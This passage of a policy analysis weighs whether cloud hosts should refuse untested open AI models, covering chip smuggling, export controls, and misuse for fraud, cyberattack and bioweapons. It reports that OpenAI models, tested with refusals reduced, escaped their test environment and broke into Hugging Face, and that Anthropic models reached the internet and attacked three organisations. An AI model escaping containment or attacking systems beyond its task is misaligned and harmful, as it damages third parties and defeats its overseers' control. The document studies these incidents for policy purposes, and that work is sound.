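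Owning a cluster suits a state or a large company. Gomes cites an American criminal case about a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for about 160 clusters like the one Hyperstack used to run K3. People with that much money can get chips illegally, though they probably want them for more than getting around a host's refusal.

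Pooling private machines to run a large model is possible but unattractive. In *The Chip, Not the Code*, a personal newsletter, Gretzinger asserts that people can already run open models in a decentralised way, but gives no figures. The research system Petals demonstrated the method in 2022. Each volunteer's machine held a few of the model's layers and passed its results to the next, and together they produced about one token a second from a model with 176 billion weights.

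K3 is sixteen times as large. Each of its 93 layers takes up about 17 GB, so a gaming card with 24 GB of memory could hold only one, and the pool would need 93 cards. If each step between machines took 30 milliseconds, generating a token would take almost three seconds. An average software task uses 158,000 tokens, so it would take about five days. The user would also have to trust 93 strangers' machines with the work.

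The easiest alternative for anyone who doesn't need the strongest model is a smaller one. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run quantised models on home computers, where, as Gomes notes, no cloud company can monitor them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes, in discussing controls on training, that training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing power every year, while the most capable models need more and more. A duty on hosts could therefore continue to cover only the newest dangerous abilities.

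### How strong the displacement argument is

Alexander thinks open models have made control over cloud companies partly obsolete. Ansari cites Gomes's conclusion that restricting access without governing the hardware "simply displaces risk", and agrees that rules for platforms cover the traffic that passes through them but nothing that runs on a customer's own machine.

Gomes claims only that restrictions "may displace risks" if people have no supervised alternative, because demand then moves to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips. Gomes expects more of the activity to remain auditable if monitored clouds stay available and access to them is subsidised.

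An allow-list is closer to this second case, even without a subsidy, because hosts could still offer every model that had passed. A programmer who could no longer get K3 would probably switch to another strong model the same day. The people with a good reason to look for K3 elsewhere would be those who wanted the skill that made it fail the test. Displacement would therefore be small overall but concentrated among the people who worry the regulator most.

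Gomes's evidence does not show how many of them would move. Besides the smuggling case, it includes a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Employees evidently ignore such bans when the tool is a website, but that is a poor guide to how many people would rent 32 chips and install a model on them.

### Reaching foreign hosts through their chips

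Most hosts outside China depend on chips designed in the United States, so American export law might offer a way to reach them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 already controls some foreign data centres in this way, but its controls depend on whom the centres serve.

Before then, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that nobody was allowed to ship to China. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS decided that supplying computing power remotely was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

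The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the control to the chips. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A customer counts as based there if it or its parent company has its headquarters there.

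Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one. The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

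Suppose a data centre in Norway has 1,000 H100s. The chips need a licence if the data centre rents them all to Moonshot, which uses them to sell K3 around the world, but not if a Norwegian company uses them to run K3 and sells the answers to a bank in Paris. BIS's stated aim is to stop Chinese developers from training advanced models on American chips. As a side effect, the rule may also make it harder for them to expand their own services abroad.

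To cover untested models, the rule would have to depend on what a data centre runs as well as whom it serves. It already does to some extent, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. But it would need several other changes.

The threshold would have to be much lower, because Hyperstack's cluster of 32 H100s is about 4% of it. Requiring a licence for every group of 32 chips would burden thousands of companies that have nothing to do with hosting, so the lower threshold should apply only to companies that sell access to models.

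Exporters are responsible only for what they know, so the government would have to publish a list of tested models, and chip sellers would have to ask data centres whether they followed it. A host with its own chips could answer easily, but a data centre that rents out bare machines would have to rely on its tenants for the answer.

BIS would also have to define models again for export law. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models but not on those of open ones. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November rule formally abolished it.

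The bureau's legal authority is uncertain too. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, argues that export controls do not clearly cover chips that customers rent through the cloud. On 12 January 2026 the House passed a bill to change this, as Latham & Watkins report, but IAPS considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. Even if the bill became law, the government would have to stretch its power over access to chips to cover a foreign host that sells only a model's answers.

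Licences for new chips are a simpler way to put pressure on hosts. The November rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make following the American list a condition of these licences. It has attached conditions before, in a January rule that required recipients of certain chips sold to China to show sufficient security procedures (BIS, 2026).

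The bureau can also act fast. It issued the November rule as "interim final", which let it skip much of the normal process (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The harder problem is political. Singapore might accept a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies more readily than an American list of the models Singaporean companies may sell to Singaporean citizens.

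This pressure would work best on large foreign hosts that want to buy the next generation of chips. It would have little effect on a small host that already owns 32 old chips and doesn't plan to expand, and American officials would have to find that host before they could pressure it at all.

### Fraud and low-skill cybercrime

Mass email fraud requires a lot of text but not a very capable model. A million emails of 500 tokens each would cost about $5,000 to write with K3.1 Pro at $10 per million output tokens, but a fraudster doesn't need K3.1 Pro. WormGPT, a tool that criminals could buy in 2023 to write fraudulent emails, reportedly used GPT-J, an open model with just 6 billion weights. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card today are far better than GPT-J, so refusing to host the largest untested models would prevent hardly any of this kind of fraud.

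Hacking by beginners is different because they rely on the model for skills they lack. K3 completed the institutes' simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. If 1.4% of those are output, as in DeepSeek's traffic on the best-documented day, ten attempts of that length would produce 14 million output tokens. Generating them on Hyperstack's old chips would take nearly twelve days and cost about $18,000, not counting input processing. Based on AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, ten attempts would cost about $460.

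One short rental on old chips is therefore not enough for this job, and many beginners would give up. Lack of skill would stop fewer of them than one might expect, because a permitted chatbot can guide them through installing the model. The cost of a long rental and the need to give payment details probably deter more of them.

Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, similarly expects in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that restrictions on weights would make attacks harder for low-tier attackers and do very little against well-resourced ones. This benefit is plausible, but its size is unknown because no host publishes how many of its customers use open models for crime.

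### Skilled cyberattack

One of the few documented attacks with an open model ran through a host. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The malware used a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, accessed through Hugging Face's online service, to generate commands, then ran them on the victim's computer to collect information and documents.

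The attackers could have run a model of that size on a single graphics card. They may have preferred a well-known service because connections to it look less suspicious. Even skilled attackers will evidently use a host if it is convenient. But the duty would not have covered such a small model, and a group like APT28 could easily have run it elsewhere.

A skilled group can also rent better chips than a beginner would. At the 370 tokens a second that vLLM measured on sixteen new chips, the same 14 million output tokens would take about ten and a half hours, so a short rental would be enough. The group may earn back the rental cost many times over, because attackers can use a working browser exploit against thousands of people before the software company fixes the flaw.

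Refusal can also make attacks harder to investigate. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that it is difficult to trace an attack to a particular open model when the attackers run it themselves and leave no outside record. A host can keep records that police could later request, but police lose that evidence if attackers move to their own machines.

Letting hosts serve a model of moderate cyber skill with monitoring may therefore be better than making them refuse it. Refusal makes more sense for a model whose skills are so far ahead that even a few weeks' delay would give defenders time to fix the flaws it can find.

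### Biological weapons

Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs good advice but not much text. A hundred long answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 200,000 tokens, which Hyperstack's cluster could generate for a single user in under ten hours for about $610. One short rental would be enough, and slow answers would hardly matter in a project that takes months of laboratory work.

Anthropic worries that biology may favour the attacker. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. If so, a duty that stopped nine out of ten would-be attackers would be useful but not enough to keep people safe, because the tenth could cause more harm than the other nine would have caused together.

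It is uncertain how likely this is. Open models have not played an important part in any publicly documented biological attack. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 did not establish whether the model's biology answers were correct, and an attacker would still need materials and practical skill. Hosts could keep dangerous advice away from people who act on impulse, but testing is useful against a determined person only if it happens before anyone can download the model.

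### State use

Governments do not need a commercial host. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on classified computers with no outside connection and without an agreement with OpenAI. Other governments can do the same with K3. They can afford the chips, and some can train their own models.

Anthropic's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build a model more powerful than any in the United States and use it to gain military superiority or repress people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the developer publishes the model's weights, and the worst such model might stay secret. A duty on hosts wouldn't prevent it. At most, the duty would inconvenience state-backed hackers who use a host because it is convenient, as the operators of LAMEHUG did.

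### Accidents in ordinary business use

A duty on hosts should work much better against accidents. A company that uses an AI agent for customer service or programming wants it to work reliably and has no particular reason to evade a safety rule. If its host dropped an unsafe model, the company would normally switch to a different model. It also needs the agent every day, so a short rental would not meet its needs.

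The best-known accidents so far have involved closed models run by their own developers. Just Security reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached the open internet and attacked the security systems of three organisations. Both companies discovered the breaches days or weeks later. These cases show that agents can do serious damage without anyone intending it, but there is no good public count of how often hosted open models do so in ordinary businesses.

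They also suggest that tests will miss some faults, since the developers knew these models better than any outside tester could. The duty to withdraw a model may therefore prevent more accidents than the initial test. A host might notice the same strange behaviour in many customers' records before any one customer realised that its own system was not the cause.

Some businesses run open models themselves and would fall outside the duty. A regulator could still publish a warning, and most of these businesses would have good reason to follow it.

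### Anthropic's objection

In Anthropic's July 2026 post, chief executive Dario Amodei rejected the idea of banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. He argued that a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and would only protect American AI companies from competition.

This is largely right as an objection to a ban on use when the danger is deliberate misuse, because a bank that stops using K3 does not make K3 any less available to a criminal. But a duty on hosts would also affect the host's other customers, who may be anyone in the world with an email address and a means of payment.

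That reply is sound but does not prove much by itself, because a criminal whom a host refuses may rent chips or open an account abroad. It is most convincing for beginners in cybercrime, less convincing for skilled groups, and weak for a determined biological attacker. It does not answer Anthropic's objection in the case of states.

Accidents are a better answer to the objection. Amodei's description of the risk includes models with "serious alignment problems", and such a model can do damage even when an honest company is using it. Many of these accidents would probably happen at legitimate American businesses.

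A duty on hosts could also partly fill a gap in Anthropic's proposal for global testing. Until China agrees to that proposal, the United States could at least require American hosts to wait until a model has been tested before offering it.

### What defenders would lose

People who defend computer systems often need a model that will analyse or even write an attack. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI was testing its models on an internal hacking benchmark, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment through a flaw in the system that supplied its software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem.

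Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with its own copy of GLM-5.2 because a closed model refused to help. Mishcon de Reya uses this case to argue that restricting defenders' tools does real harm and has almost no safety benefit if the attackers include states, insiders or laboratories testing models without safeguards.

The argument has less force against a duty on hosts, because self-hosting would remain lawful. Many defenders would prefer to self-host anyway. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, one of the most credible uses of open models is analyzing private code that cannot be sent to an outside service.

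The duty would be harder on small security firms and independent researchers. They could rent chips, but setting up 32 of them in the first hour of an intrusion would delay their response. Incident-response companies could keep a self-hosted model ready for their clients, though someone would have to pay for the idle machines.

A better solution would let hosts offer restricted models to defenders whose identity and work they had checked. Mishcon de Reya favours something similar, "tiered access with real accountability attached". This exemption would have to start the day a model is released. GLM-5.2 was about a month old when Hugging Face needed it, and under an allow-list its test result might still have been pending.
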